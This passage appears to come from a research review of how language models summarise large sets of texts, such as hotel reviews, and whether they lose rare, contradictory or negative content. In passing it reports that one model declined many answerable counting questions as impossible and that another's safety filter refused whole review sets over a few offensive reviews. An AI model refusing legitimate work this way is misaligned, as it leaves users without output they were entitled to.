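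On scientific papers and news articles, faithfulness often followed the same U-shaped curve as retrieval. On a set of scientific abstracts, it was highest at the beginning. The researchers then moved the most important documents to the beginning, middle or end of the input and had models summarise it again. For one collection, the *Summary of a Haystack* documents, they reused existing summaries. The average faithfulness scores were:

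| | Important documents first | In the middle | Last |
|---|---|---|---|
| News articles | 83.5 | 81.0 | 83.1 |
| Scientific abstracts | 75.6 | 73.5 | 75.6 |
| Sections of arXiv papers | 77.2 | 73.7 | 71.8 |
| Sections of PubMed papers | 80.6 | 83.5 | 80.4 |
| *Summary of a Haystack* documents | 66.4 | 68.7 | 85.5 |

Summaries were least faithful when the important documents were in the middle in only two of the five collections, and by only about 2 points. Position mattered most in the *Summary of a Haystack* collection, where summaries were far more faithful when the important documents came last. That collection is the most like the hotel reviews because it has about 100 documents per topic, while the others have five. Wan and colleagues suggest that models focus on the end once the input is long enough. When they added documents one at a time in a separate test, faithfulness in several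 collections fell and then recovered.

The tools for measuring faithfulness were also unreliable. When GPT-4o checked summaries against all the documents at once, the order of the documents changed how well it agreed with human judges. On news summaries, its accuracy ranged from 52.2% to 60.0%, where guessing scores 50%. MiniCheck avoids this problem because it checks each document separately, but its accuracy averaged only 61.4%. A dip of 2 points could therefore come from the checker's mistakes. The U-shaped curves are somewhat more credible, since they also appeared when GPT-4o did the checking.

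Like the citation scores in *Summary of a Haystack*, these scores cover only what a summary includes, so they can't reveal omissions.

### When passages contradict one another

Hotel guests often disagree, and a model can misreport a disagreement even when it has found both sides. Kurfalı and Östling (2025), in *Conflicting Needles in a Haystack*, planted three incompatible statements in Wikipedia articles cut to about 7,000 tokens. The text might separately name Fyrundell, Zequarith and Dralveth as the capital of Xaltruvia, an invented country. They varied where each statement appeared and whether it appeared once, twice or five times, then asked the model for the capital.

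Across ten models, 82.6% of the answers gave a single name, 14.2% gave more than one, and 3.1% expressed doubt or declined to answer. But all ten were open models or small commercial ones. In a preliminary trial with 50 texts, the larger GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 consistently identified the contradiction and typically declined to choose a name. The prompt also ended with "Answer:", which encourages a single-name answer, so the results may overstate how often models would fail to mention a conflict in a longer reply.

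Repeating a statement made the models much more likely to select it. If three statements are otherwise equal, each should have a one-in-three chance of selection. The estimated effects imply that repeating one of them five times near the start of the text raises its chance to 54% for Llama 3.3 70B, 74% for Qwen2.5-7B and 97% for Llama 3.1 8B.

The paper's abstract also reports a bias towards recent statements, but the detailed results don't show a general one. Some models favoured the last of the three statements and others avoided it, although several strongly favoured it when it was close to the end of the text. Models also favoured some invented names over others. Llama 3.1 8B, for instance, tended to avoid Zequarith, although its training data could not have contained anything about the place.

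The effect of repetition is the main concern for a minority report. Suppose 300 of the 970 satisfied guests write that their rooms were spotless, while 30 guests report bedbugs. If a model treats these as rival answers to one question and picks the more frequent one, it will state that the rooms are clean. Frequency is a poor guide here because guests stayed in different rooms on different nights, so all 330 reports can be true. It is a reasonable guide when only one answer can be right, as with the name of a capital.

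This is an inference, because Kurfalı and Östling used neutral facts and repeated a statement at most five times. The trial with GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 gives some reason to expect larger models to mention the disagreement, at least when the user asks directly about cleanliness.

### Noticing what is missing

One way to catch an omission is to give a model both the reviews and the summary and ask what the summary left out. Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025), in *AbsenceBench*, tested a much easier version of this task. They gave models an original text and a copy with about a tenth of the lines removed, and asked for the missing lines, which a simple program could find perfectly. The texts were poems, sequences of numbers and changes to computer code, and the whole input averaged only 5,000 tokens.

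*Croissant Tasks* (2026), which proposes a standard format for describing AI tests, reran AbsenceBench after one of the original models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had been withdrawn. It used two prompts, the one from the original paper and a more generic one. The F1 scores were:

| | Poems | Numbers | Code changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 38.4 | 48.1 | 39.4 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with reasoning | 72.7 | 96.0 | 40.0 |
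| Gemini 2.5 Flash, with reasoning | 87.3 | 95.4 | 30.9 |
| 2026 rerun, original prompt | 98.6 | 100.0 | 44.7 |
| 2026 rerun, generic prompt | 98.6 | 100.0 | 23.4 |

In the original study, models were much better at finding additions than omissions. When Fu and colleagues inserted lines from Harry Potter instead of deleting lines, the three models they tested scored about 99.5 on poems and at least 86.2 on code. They argue that omissions are harder to find because a deleted line leaves no token in the copy for the model to attend to. When they marked each gap with the words "missing line", Claude 3.7 Sonnet's average score without reasoning rose from 66.9 to 83.3. This fits their explanation but doesn't prove it, because the marker also shows where each gap is, which turns the task into an ordinary search.

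Models also scored worse when fewer lines were missing. Fu and colleagues suggest that scattered gaps interrupt a model more than long ones do. The scoring may also contribute, because a model that wrongly lists ten extra lines can reach a precision of at most 50% when ten lines are missing, but up to 83% when 50 are.

By 2026, the poems and numbers were nearly solved, but only after the researchers split the work into smaller batches and added automatic checks. The first full reruns had done much worse. Code remained difficult because the model fabricated omissions. Most of its errors were lines that it reported as missing when they were still there. With the original prompt, the model found 99.9% of the missing lines, but it listed an average of 13 lines per example when fewer than four were missing. With the generic prompt, it listed 26.

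A summary is harder to check than a poem with missing lines, because it rewords its source and is supposed to leave most of it out. Fox and colleagues studied a task closer to checking a summary, in which a model reads the transcript of a medical consultation and judges the note written from it. They made 500 pairs of notes that differed by one error and measured how reliably the judge scored the flawed note below the intact one, with 0.5 as chance. Across eight judge designs, the results were 0.79 to 0.94 when the error was an added or altered fact, but only 0.50 to 0.63 when it was an omission. Physicians in a separate study caught omissions about as often as they caught objective errors, so a gap this large is not inherent to the task.

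Fox and colleagues argue that "Is anything missing?" gives the model nothing specific to check. When they had a model list the facts in the transcript and then look for each one in the note, the more sensitive of two methods caught 36.9% of the notes with omissions and raised false alarms on 6.2%. So if a traveller asks a model whether its summary left anything out, a "no" is weak evidence that the summary is complete. "Does the summary mention bedbugs?" is a far easier question, but only a traveller who already suspects bedbugs would think to ask it.

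## What happens to content that is rare in the input

A model may have to find the first hotel's 30 bedbug reports, count them, or decide whether they belong in a short summary. Researchers have studied all three tasks, but seldom with content that makes up as little as 3% of the input.

### Picking out rare sentences

Ghorbanpour and Fraser (2025), in *Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Harmful Contents in Long Input*, tested whether models can pick out harmful sentences from a longer text. They used three collections of tweets and Wikipedia comments, labelled for hate speech, offensive language and toxicity. The average sentence was about 30 tokens long. For each test, they mixed harmful and harmless sentences at random, numbered them, and asked the model for the numbers of the harmful ones.

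Harmful sentences made up 5%, 10%, 25% or 50% of the input, which was 600, 1,500, 3,000 or 6,000 tokens long. At 6,000 tokens and 5%, about 10 of 200 sentences were harmful. The researchers ran each setting 128 times with newly drawn sentences, on Llama 3 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Mistral 7B.

As a baseline, the models were also given one sentence at a time, and they recognised 94% to 98% of the toxic comments and 70% to 90% of the hateful or offensive sentences. In the numbered lists, recall stayed below this baseline and fell as the input grew.

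Recall was also lower when harmful sentences were rarer, even when the input length stayed the same. In a separate test, the researchers kept the number of harmful sentences constant and added harmless ones, up to a total of 200 sentences. Recall and precision both fell, but this test can't separate the effects of rarity and length, because adding harmless sentences changes both.

The paper's abstract reports that performance peaks when 25% of the input is harmful, which seems to contradict this. The peak is in macro-F1, the average of two F1 scores, one for harmful sentences and one for harmless ones. Between 25% and 50%, precision and recall for harmful sentences kept improving, but the models got worse at recognising harmless ones, so the average levelled off or fell. (The abstract also gives the lowest share as 1%, but the experiments start at 5%.)

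Part of this curve's shape comes from how macro-F1 is calculated. Suppose a detector always finds 70% of the harmful sentences and always flags 10% of the harmless ones. Its macro-F1 would still rise from 66 when 5% of the sentences are harmful to 80 at 25%, and would be 80 again at 50%. The peak is therefore not evidence that models overlook harmful content when it is very common.

Some of the fall in recall for rare sentences may come from the models marking fewer sentences when fewer are harmful. In the numbered lists, the models marked roughly the right number of sentences, but often the wrong ones. A model that marked the right number at random would find 5% of the harmful sentences when 5% are harmful, and 50% when half are. These models did better than that. A fairer comparison would hold the rate of false alarms constant and check whether the model finds the same harmful sentence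 less often when harmful sentences are rarer.

Ghorbanpour and Fraser also separated explicit harm from implicit harm, which a reader has to infer. Given one sentence at a time, Qwen2.5 found 87% of the explicitly offensive sentences and 59% of the implicit ones. Explicit harm was also easier to find than implicit harm in the numbered lists. Implicit complaints in reviews may be harder to find too, such as "I woke up with bites all over my arms", which suggests bedbugs without naming them.

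These are small models from 2023 and 2024, and the inputs were short, although the pattern held for Qwen2.5 and Mistral with inputs of up to 30,000 tokens. The sentences were unrelated to one another. They were also abusive, which hotel complaints usually aren't. Developers train models to detect abuse, so rare complaints could be harder to pick out than these results suggest, or easier if their topic stands out.

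### Why precision falls when items are rare

Precision falls as items become rarer, even if the model is just as good at recognising them. If complaints make up a share p of the reviews, and the model flags a share r of the complaints (its recall) and a share f of the other reviews (its false alarm rate), then:

precision = pr / (pr + (1 − p)f)

For example, suppose that a model checks 1,000 reviews, finds 90% of the complaints and wrongly flags 5% of the rest:

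| Complaints in 1,000 reviews | Complaints found | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 (3%) | 27 | 48.5 | 36% |
| 250 (25%) | 225 | 37.5 | 86% |
| 500 (50%) | 450 | 25 | 95% |

At 3% prevalence, nearly two-thirds of the flagged reviews are false alarms, such as a review that says there were no bedbugs. For precision to reach 86% at this prevalence, the false alarm rate would have to fall from 5% to under 0.5%.

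In Ghorbanpour and Fraser's tests, Llama 3 read comments one at a time to flag toxic ones. Its precision was 28% on the full collection, in which 11% of the comments were toxic, and 76% on a balanced version, in which half were. Its recall was 98% both times, and calculating from these figures gives a false positive rate of about 30% both times, meaning it flagged about 30% of the harmless comments. The difference in precision therefore came entirely from the prevalence of toxic comments. If only 3% of the comments were toxic, the same model would have a precision of about 9%.

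A developer who wants to avoid false statements may tell the model to report only what it is sure of. The model has to be much stricter with rare content than with common content to reach the same precision, and a stricter model will usually miss more real complaints.

The harm from false alarms depends on what the summary states. "Some guests reported bedbugs" is true if even a few of the 75 or so flagged reviews are genuine, but "75 guests reported bedbugs" is badly wrong. A complaint from a single guest is the hardest case because, with the same recall and false alarm rate, the one genuine report would be among about 50 false alarms, if the model flagged it at all.

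### Counting and combining

To write that 3% of guests reported bedbugs, a model has to classify every review and combine the results. Bertsch, Pratapa and colleagues (2025), in *Oolong*, built a test of this kind of task from ten existing collections of labelled texts, including app reviews and film reviews labelled positive or negative. They filled the context window with short texts from one collection, without the labels, and asked questions such as how many texts belonged to each category. Harder questions asked about particular users or about changes over time. These are some of the average scores:

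| | 8,000 tokens | 32,000 tokens | 128,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 90.9 | 81.9 | 62.4 |
| GPT-5 | 85.6 | 76.1 | 46.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 74.4 | 55.7 | 48.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 61.8 | 47.3 | 23.1 |

The hotel's 1,000 reviews are about as long as the longest inputs in the table. But the scoring heavily penalises errors that would hardly matter to a traveller, such as counting 25 reports of bedbugs instead of 30. A numerical answer earns 0.75 to the power of its error, so if the right count is 30, an answer of 29 earns 0.75 points, 25 earns 0.24 and 20 earns 0.06. The test also draws each category's share at random, so these scores average over common and rare categories and don't show how much worse models do with rare ones.

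Bertsch and colleagues then gave four models the correct label for every text, so the models no longer had to classify anything. Scores rose by only 0.8 to 10.9 points. The models could mostly classify the texts but had difficulty keeping track of so many.

Many of the lost points came from questions that the models didn't answer. With 256,000 tokens of input, GPT-5 attempted 83% of the questions and answered 44.5% of those correctly. GPT-5.2 attempted only 32%, often describing the task as impossible, but answered 52.8% of those correctly. It scored lower than GPT-5 mainly because it declined more often. GPT-5.2 does very well on MRCR, where the task is to find one particular text. Gemini 2.5 Pro returned nothing for 64% of the questions because it reached its output limit while still reasoning.

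In *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models*, Dai and Fan (2026) tested how high 205 models could count by giving them a string of identical items, such as the letter "a" repeated and separated by commas, and asking how many there were. Each model was almost always exactly right up to some number and then failed abruptly. Half of the measured limits were below about 50 items, and the highest was 627. Claude Fable 5 reached 317. Turning on reasoning made no difference to the typical model, although reasoning used about 224 times as many tokens.

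Reviews should be easier for a model to count than identical letters. A note such as "review 212: bedbugs" identifies one review, while a note about one "a" among hundreds can't be matched to a particular letter. Dai and Fan found that models could handle much longer tasks when they could write down a running value. GPT-4o also improved when it kept a running list of matching résumés, which fits this explanation.

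Written reasoning still doesn't make long counts reliable. *Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations* (2026) tested models with and without reasoning on counting up to 20 needles in up to 20,000 tokens. Reasoning helped most when there were many needles, but accuracy still fell as the input grew. The paper treats counting N needles as N steps that can each fail independently. With a 1% chance of failure per step, a model would count all 30 bedbug reports correctly 74% of the time (0.99³⁰); with a 5% chance, it would do so 21% of the time. An exact number in a summary of many reviews is therefore less trustworthy than a statement that several guests reported the same problem.

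### Unusual opinions in summaries

A model that can find and count rare opinions may still leave them out of a summary. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) examined this with ten questions on subjects such as tipping, tariffs and refugees. For each question, 300 people in the United States wrote an answer in their own words, giving 3,000 opinions. The researchers asked 18 models for an overall summary of the answers to each question, in a prompt that did not mention minority views.

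They then measured how well each summary represented each person. To do this at scale, they trained a small judge model on most of the ratings from another 4,500 people, who had each written an opinion on a question and rated how well a summary reflected it, among other qualities. The model scored how well each summary represented each opinion it was based on, from 0 to 1.

The researchers identified minority opinions by converting each answer into an embedding and looking for answers with few close neighbours. Summaries represented these unusual answers less well than the others, by 0.036 on average. All 18 models showed this gap, which ranged from 0.031 to 0.040. When the researchers selected the same proportion of answers at random, the difference was 0.001.

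The gap is consistent but small. The 0-to-1 scale is a compressed version of one that runs from −1 to 7, so 0.036 equals about 0.3 points on that original scale, where people gave ratings from 1 to 5. For comparison, the best and worst models' overall scores differed by 0.07. Some unusual opinions could still have lost much more than the average. If a tenth of them each lost 0.36 and the rest lost nothing, the average gap would be the same.

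The judge is a more serious problem. Its scores had a correlation of about 0.48 with people's ratings, and only 0.20 for representativeness on two new questions. Random errors would mostly cancel out over so many opinions, so a weak correlation alone doesn't explain the gap. But the judge may give lower scores to any opinion with unusual wording, even when the summary includes it. That would produce a similar gap for every model, and the gap was in fact similar. The random groups can't rule this out because most of their answers had ordinary wording. Asking people with unusual opinions to rate the summaries would be a better check.

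Unusual wording is also a poor measure of whether an opinion is in the minority. For the tariff question, the researchers looked for unusual answers separately among people who were for, against or undecided. Someone on the majority side with an unusual argument could therefore count as a minority, while someone on the minority side with a familiar argument would not. One answer they identified was that tariffs are good because they restart conversations about race.

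For two of the questions, the researchers also collected 1,000 new answers each and asked participants whether they thought their opinion differed from that of most people in the country. Summaries represented those who answered "yes" less well, by up to 0.08 on tariffs and about 0.02 on how AI had changed people's lives. But people can be wrong about what others think, and the answers picked out by the two methods overlapped by less than 10%.

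Neither method counts how many people held the same view. The study is therefore reasonable evidence that summaries represent atypical answers slightly less well, but weak evidence that models drop a view because few people hold it. Where an answer appears in the input doesn't seem to explain the results. The researchers checked two of the models with 500 and 1,000 opinions and found no consistent advantage for answers at the beginning or end.

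### Proportional and equal coverage

To decide whether a summary under-represents a group, one needs a standard for how much space the group should get. Proportional coverage gives each group the same share of the summary as it has of the input. If group k wrote nₖ of the N reviews and gets wₖ of the summary's W words, then:

wₖ / W = nₖ / N

In a proportional summary, the bedbug reports would get 3% of the words. In a 150-word summary, that is 4.5 words, just enough for "Some guests reported bedbugs." In a 50-word summary, it is 1.5 words, which is too few for a useful statement. So even a proportional summary would omit the bedbugs if it were short enough.

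Equal coverage could mean giving each of the K groups the same amount of space, so that wₖ / W = 1/K. The bedbug complaints would then take up half of the summary, or 75 words, and mislead readers about a hotel that 97% of its guests liked.

Li, Zhang and Chaturvedi (2025), in *Improving Fairness of Large Language Models in Multi-document Summarization*, use a different definition, in which each review should be equally likely to be covered, whichever group it belongs to. For each review, they estimate the probability that it supports each sentence of the summary, and average these probabilities over the sentences. They then subtract the average for all reviews. The result, c, is positive if the summary covers a review better than average and negative if it covers it worse. If c̄ₖ is the average of c in group k, the measure is:

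EC = (|c̄₁| + |c̄₂| + … + |c̄ₖ|) / K

where the sum runs over all K groups. A value of zero is the fairest. With two groups, EC is half the difference between their average probabilities.

Suppose a summary of the hotel reviews has ten sentences. Each sentence of praise has support from 30% of the satisfied guests and none of the guests who reported bedbugs. Each sentence about bedbugs has support from all 30 guests who reported them and nobody else.

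| Sentences about bedbugs | Average for satisfied guests | Average for bedbug reporters | EC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 0.00 | 0.150 |
| 1 | 0.27 | 0.10 | 0.085 |
| 2 | 0.24 | 0.20 | 0.020 |
| 3 | 0.21 | 0.30 | 0.045 |
| 5 | 0.15 | 0.50 | 0.175 |

The fairest of these summaries has two sentences about bedbugs, which is 20% of the text for 3% of the reviews. The share is this high because the guests who reported bedbugs all make the same point, while the satisfied guests praise different things and each agrees with only some of the praise. By this measure, giving half the summary to bedbugs is slightly less fair than leaving them out. The result depends on the invented numbers. If the guests who reported bedbugs also liked the location, the summary would need fewer sentences about bedbugs to treat both groups equally.

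Li and colleagues also measure coverage parity, which averages c for each group over a collection of summaries before taking absolute values. If half the summaries favour one group and half favour the other, each summary has a high EC but the collection has good parity. They tested three small models on sets of eight Amazon reviews, grouped as negative, neutral or positive. Before any extra training, EC was about 8 percentage points and parity about 2 to 3, so individual summaries were often unbalanced, but much of the imbalance cancelled out across the collection. Some of the imbalance is probably due to chance, because a group may have only one review in a set of eight.

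A simpler measure is coverage, the share of a group's distinct points that appear in the summary. If all 30 guests report only bedbugs, they make one distinct point, so their coverage is 100% if the summary mentions it and 0% if it doesn't. Coverage ignores how much space the summary gives the point, but it is closest to what a traveller needs to know.

### When leaving out a rare view is a fault

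None of these measures accounts for how serious a complaint is. If 30 guests disliked the curtains and 30 reported bedbugs, both complaints would get the same amount of space.

Researchers also disagree about what a summary of opinions is for. Nayeem and Rafiei (2024), in *LFOSum*, expect a good summary to capture the most common views and omit unnecessary or irrelevant information. Aghaebe, Apekey and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful Summarisation under Disagreement via Belief-Level Aggregation*, see it as a failure when a summary weakens minority views and suggests a consensus that doesn't exist. Gemini 2.5 Pro classified about 40% of the films in their collection of reviews as having critics who openly contradicted each other on at least one aspect, such as the plot or the acting.

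Both positions are reasonable for different kinds of content. In the study of public opinion, one person answered the question about AI by saying that it helps them ferment kombucha. A summary of how AI has changed people's lives can leave this out, because hardly any reader needs to know it. The same is true of most one-off complaints in hotel reviews, such as one about the music in the lobby.

The omission is a fault if the missing view would change what the reader does. A rough way to judge this is to multiply the chance that a problem affects the reader by how much it would cost them. Suppose 200 of the 1,000 reviews mention a slow lift, which a guest would pay $5 to avoid, and 30 mention bedbugs, which a guest would pay $1,000 to avoid. If the shares of reviews are also the chances of having each problem, the expected cost is $1 for the lift and $30 for the bedbugs. The bedbugs matter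 30 times as much, even though more than six times as many reviews mention the lift. These amounts are invented, and the shares are only a rough guide to the chances, because unhappy guests may be more likely to write a review and the hotel may have treated the rooms since.

An omission can also make the rest of the summary wrong. "Guests found the rooms spotless" distorts what guests said if 30 of them saw insects. "Most guests found the rooms clean" may be accurate, but readers could still take it to mean that the others had only minor complaints.

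Fairness to the people who take part is another reason to include rare views in a summary of a public consultation. Respondents were promised a hearing, so they may have a claim to be represented even if their view is unlikely to change the decision. The argument about bedbugs concerns the interests of the summary's reader instead, so a system designed for one purpose may be unsuitable for the other.

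### Complaints among 1,500 hotel reviews

LFOSum is unusually close to the hotel example in subject and size. Nayeem and Rafiei collected Tripadvisor reviews of 500 hotels, averaging about 1,500 reviews and 207,000 tokens per hotel. For each hotel, they also collected a list of pros and cons from Oyster, a website whose professional reviewers visit the hotels. They then gave three models the guests' reviews and asked for pros and cons.

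The models' lists of pros and cons were compared with Oyster's using ROUGE-1, which measures how many individual words two texts share. In one version, the models could write any number of pros and cons, while in the other the prompt specified the number in Oyster's list.

| | Pros | Cons | Pros, number given | Cons, number given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 29.9 | 15.7 | 31.0 | 18.4 |
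| Claude 3 Haiku | 30.7 | 20.2 | 30.5 | 19.7 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 31.5 | 17.8 | 30.3 | 18.9 |

All three models matched the professionals' pros much better than their cons. Nayeem and Rafiei suggest this is likely because negative reviews are rarer, which makes cons harder to find in such a long input. They did not test this explanation, for example by comparing hotels with many complaints to hotels with few.

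The lower scores for cons have several other possible explanations. Oyster's lists averaged 8.5 sentences of pros but only 3.8 of cons, and a shorter text offers fewer chances for words to match. Giving the models the right number of sentences raised two of the three scores for cons, but only by 1 to 3 points, so the number of sentences the models wrote explains at most a small part of the gap. The professionals may also have noticed problems that guests didn't mention, and a model that read the guests' reviews perfectly would still lose points for leaving those problems out.

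Some of the reviews were also missing from the input. GPT-4o-mini's context window held 128,000 tokens and Claude 3 Haiku's held 200,000, so the researchers removed the oldest reviews when a hotel had too many to fit. For a hotel with an average amount of review text, GPT-4o-mini could have received no more than about 62% of it. However, Gemini 1.5 Flash had room for a million tokens and still scored much lower on cons than on pros, so the missing reviews can't be the main cause of the gap.

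The comparison also can't separate the effect of rarity from that of negative tone. Because the prompt included an explicit instruction to list cons, the comparison doesn't test whether the models would include complaints without one.

Rare content sometimes had too much influence. When Gemini 1.5 Flash could choose the number of pros and cons, it produced valid summaries for only 372 of the 500 hotels. Nayeem and Rafiei found that sensitive or inappropriate passages, such as an insulting remark about a manager that mentioned his race, had triggered the model's safety mechanism. A few such reviews among 1,500 could therefore prevent the model from summarising the whole set.

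The researchers also tested a system that selects sentences before the model writes anything. It picks up to 15 terms that appear often in the reviews and retrieves 10 or 20 sentences for each. A problem that only a handful of guests mention can't be one of these terms, so the model can report it only if a sentence about it is retrieved under a broader term such as "room".

One of the measures used to check these summaries also favours the majority. It counts a summary sentence's sentiment as correct if it matches the most common non-neutral sentiment about that subject in the retrieved sentences. Suppose 17 of 20 retrieved sentences praise the rooms and three report bedbugs. A summary sentence stating that some guests found bedbugs in their rooms would be accurate, but the measure would count it as an error.

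## Whether negative content is lost more often than positive content

A summary could omit the bedbug reports because they are rare, but it may also be more likely to omit them because they are negative. There are three rival accounts of how models treat tone. The first is that models are biased towards positive content, so they keep praise but soften or omit complaints. The second is that they make both praise and complaints more neutral. The third is that there is no general rule, and the direction of the change depends on the material and the system.

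The first two make different predictions:

| | Negative texts | Neutral texts | Positive texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models favour the positive | Summaries are milder | Some summaries are positive | Summaries stay positive |
| Models flatten all feeling | Summaries are milder | Summaries stay neutral | Summaries are milder |

A model's summaries of negative texts could be milder than the originals because it tones down negative content in particular or because it tones down all strong sentiment. To distinguish these explanations, researchers have to examine summaries of praise as well as complaints.

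Average scores can mislead too. Suppose that satisfied guests' reviews score +0.8, bedbug reports score −0.8, and a model's summaries halve every score. The first hotel's average falls from 0.75 to 0.38, which looks like a negative bias, while the second hotel's rises from −0.75 to −0.38, which looks like a positive one. A researcher who studied mostly negative material could therefore mistake this uniform weakening for a positive bias.

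A summary can also change the tone of a complaint without losing its content. If it turns a guest's "We were eaten alive in that disgusting room" into "A guest reported bedbugs", travellers still get the warning without the anger. The studies in this section mostly measure tone, so they are only indirect evidence about whether summaries omit complaints.

### Trending topics on Weibo

The best evidence for a positive bias comes from Weibo, a large Chinese social media platform that introduced AI-written summaries of trending hashtags in 2024. The system selects some of the posts under a hashtag and summarizes them. *Positivity Bias in AI-Generated Summaries of User-Generated Content* (2026) measured tone at both stages for 2,421 hashtags from November 2024. On average, a hashtag had about 266 posts, of which the system used about nine.

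The researchers used a sentiment model to score every text from about −2 to 2. The average was 0.39 for all posts, 0.45 for the selected posts and 1.04 for the summaries. Selection therefore raised the average by 0.06, and writing raised it by another 0.59. If selection is roughly comparable to retrieval, and writing to generation, about nine-tenths of the total rise of 0.65 happened during generation.

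The evidence of bias in the selection stage is weak. The paper reports a significant difference between the selected posts and all posts for 1,939 hashtags (80%). But the test treated the typical score of the selected posts as exact, although it came from only about nine posts. If scores follow a bell curve and every hashtag has the average number of posts, choosing nine posts at random would produce a significant difference for roughly 70% to 75% of hashtags. The main evidence is therefore the small gap between 0.39 and 0.45.

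The gap at the writing stage is far too large to be chance, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.56 to 0.62. Some of it could come from the measurement, because the sentiment model compared short, informal posts with a polished summary. An accurate summary that combines several mildly positive posts may still score higher than any one of them.

Flattening can't explain the rise, since it would have moved the average towards zero, but exaggeration might. If the summaries overstated the dominant feeling on each topic, the average would rise because most topics were positive, even though negative topics would become more negative.

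The paper doesn't report the change separately for positive and negative topics, but its analysis of whether the summaries influenced later posts provides some evidence. The sample sizes in that analysis imply that 1,567 hashtags had positive summaries and 642 (about 29%) had negative ones, so the system does write negative summaries. The summaries also broadly followed the discussion, since posts under hashtags with negative summaries scored about 1.6 points lower than posts under hashtags with positive ones.

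These figures imply that the posts averaged roughly 0.85 where the summary was positive and −0.73 where it was negative. The negative summaries could be at least as negative as the posts only if the positive summaries averaged about 1.8, close to the top of the scale. More likely, the system softened some of the negative discussions. This estimate is rough because the two analyses used slightly different sets of hashtags.

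The cause may be specific to Weibo. The researchers noticed that the selected posts often came from users with many followers or from verified institutions, and they point out that the Chinese government has long promoted "positive energy" online. Weibo may therefore have designed its system to write upbeat summaries. The result shows that a deployed system can have a positive bias, but not that language models generally do.

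### News articles in three browsers

Xia, Batorski and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias*, tested the summary buttons in Google Chrome, Microsoft Edge and Perplexity's Comet. They collected 13,777 political articles from 15 US news outlets, five each from the left, the centre and the right. In February and March 2026, they had each browser summarise every article, producing 41,331 summaries. They then used automated classifiers to label the tone of the articles and the summaries.

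On average, 34.8% of negative articles received more neutral summaries, and 8.8% of neutral articles received negative ones. These are percentages of different groups, so they can't be compared directly. If 200 out of 1,000 articles were negative, about 70 would lose negativity and about 70 of the other 800 would gain it, leaving the total unchanged. However, in the same study, a test that compares the numbers of articles rather than the percentages showed a clear overall fall in negativity.

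This measure has only two categories, negative and not negative, so it would miss any loss of praise. The labels for how an article treats each political party are more useful, because they include favourable articles:

| | Favourable articles with more neutral summaries | Hostile articles with more neutral summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Towards Democrats | 34.9% of 752 | 33.3% of 2,136 |
| Towards Republicans | 41.2% of 835 | 22.6% of 4,203 |
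| Both parties combined | 38% of 1,587 | 26% of 6,339 |

The last row is calculated from the other two, and an article about both parties can count twice. The browsers toned down favourable articles at least as often as hostile ones, which fits a general flattening of sentiment much better than a preference for positive content.

All three browsers softened favourable and hostile articles about Democrats at similar rates, but softened favourable articles about Republicans more often than hostile ones. The difference was largest in Edge, which softened 53% of the favourable articles about Republicans and 24% of the hostile ones. After reading examples more closely, Xia and colleagues suggest that the articles may have expressed their stances differently. For instance, an article about a politician's criminal conviction is damaging because of facts that any summary has to include, while an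 article that praises a politician may rely more on adjectives, which a summary can drop.

Per browser, about 344 articles lost their favourable stance towards Republicans when summarised, and about 950 lost their hostile one. Fewer than 5% of neutral articles gained a stance, too few to reverse the difference. The summaries were therefore less hostile to Republicans on average than the articles were, even though a favourable article was more likely to be toned down than a hostile one. Someone who compared only the averages would conclude that the browsers were biased in the party's favour, and would miss that they toned down both kinds of article.

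The browsers weakened anger much more often than fear. Anger was weaker in the summaries of 56.1% of the articles that expressed it, and it appeared in the summaries of only 2.3% of the articles that didn't. For fear, the figures were 21.2% and 11.7%. One possible reason is that anger is usually expressed by a writer or speaker, while even a bare description of a war or an epidemic can be frightening. Labelling errors may also have contributed, because the automated labels for fear agreed with human labels only 74% of the time.

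A hotel review that reports bedbugs can express both anger and alarm. If summaries of reviews follow the same pattern, they would omit the guest's anger at the receptionist more often than the alarming fact of the bedbugs, which would be a fairly good outcome for a traveller reading the summary.

Checking a summary's facts would not reveal these changes, because every sentence can be accurate and still leave readers unaware of how angry people were. Edge was the most accurate of the three browsers, with 88.3% of its sentences fully supported by the article, compared with 76.6% for Chrome. It also toned down anger most often, in 73% of angry articles.

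Qualities other than emotion also moved towards the middle. Summaries were less engaging than the original for 78.0% of the most engaging articles, and more engaging for 39.9% of the dullest. This suggests that the summaries have a standard style, and that rewriting everything in that style causes part of the flattening.

The audit tested current products as people use them, which makes it more relevant to late 2026 than experiments on older models. But each summary covered a single news article, so the audit did not test summaries that have to fit hundreds of opinions into limited space.

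### Product reviews, counted two ways

Alessa, Somane and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content*, found that models changed the sentiment in 26.42% of summaries. The models separately summarised each of 1,000 Amazon reviews of electronics and 1,000 interviews from the US broadcasters NPR and CNN. GPT-4o-mini labelled each text and each summary as positive, neutral or negative.

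An earlier version of the paper, *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?* (2025), reported 21.86% for four models. The increase comes entirely from two newer models added at the request of peer reviewers. In their reply to the reviewers, Alessa and colleagues reported that Qwen3-4B changed the sentiment of 27.8% of the Amazon reviews and 45.9% of the interviews, and that Gemma 3 27B did so for 26.5% and 41.9%. Three of the four original models changed the sentiment of only about 15% or 16% of the Amazon reviews.

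The earlier version also gives the direction of the changes. For GPT-3.5 Turbo and the Amazon reviews, they were:

| Change from review to summary | Share of all reviews |
|---|---|
| Positive to neutral | 7.4% |
| Negative to neutral | 3.9% |
| Neutral to positive | 2.6% |
| Negative to positive | 1.4% |
| Neutral to negative | 0.5% |
| Positive to negative | 0.2% |

The most common change was from positive to neutral, for this model and the other three. Alessa and colleagues concluded that models tend to play down positive sentiment in product reviews. But these figures are shares of all reviews, and a model has more chances to play down praise when the sample contains far more praise than complaints. For someone who has written a complaint, the relevant figure is the share of complaints that lose their tone.

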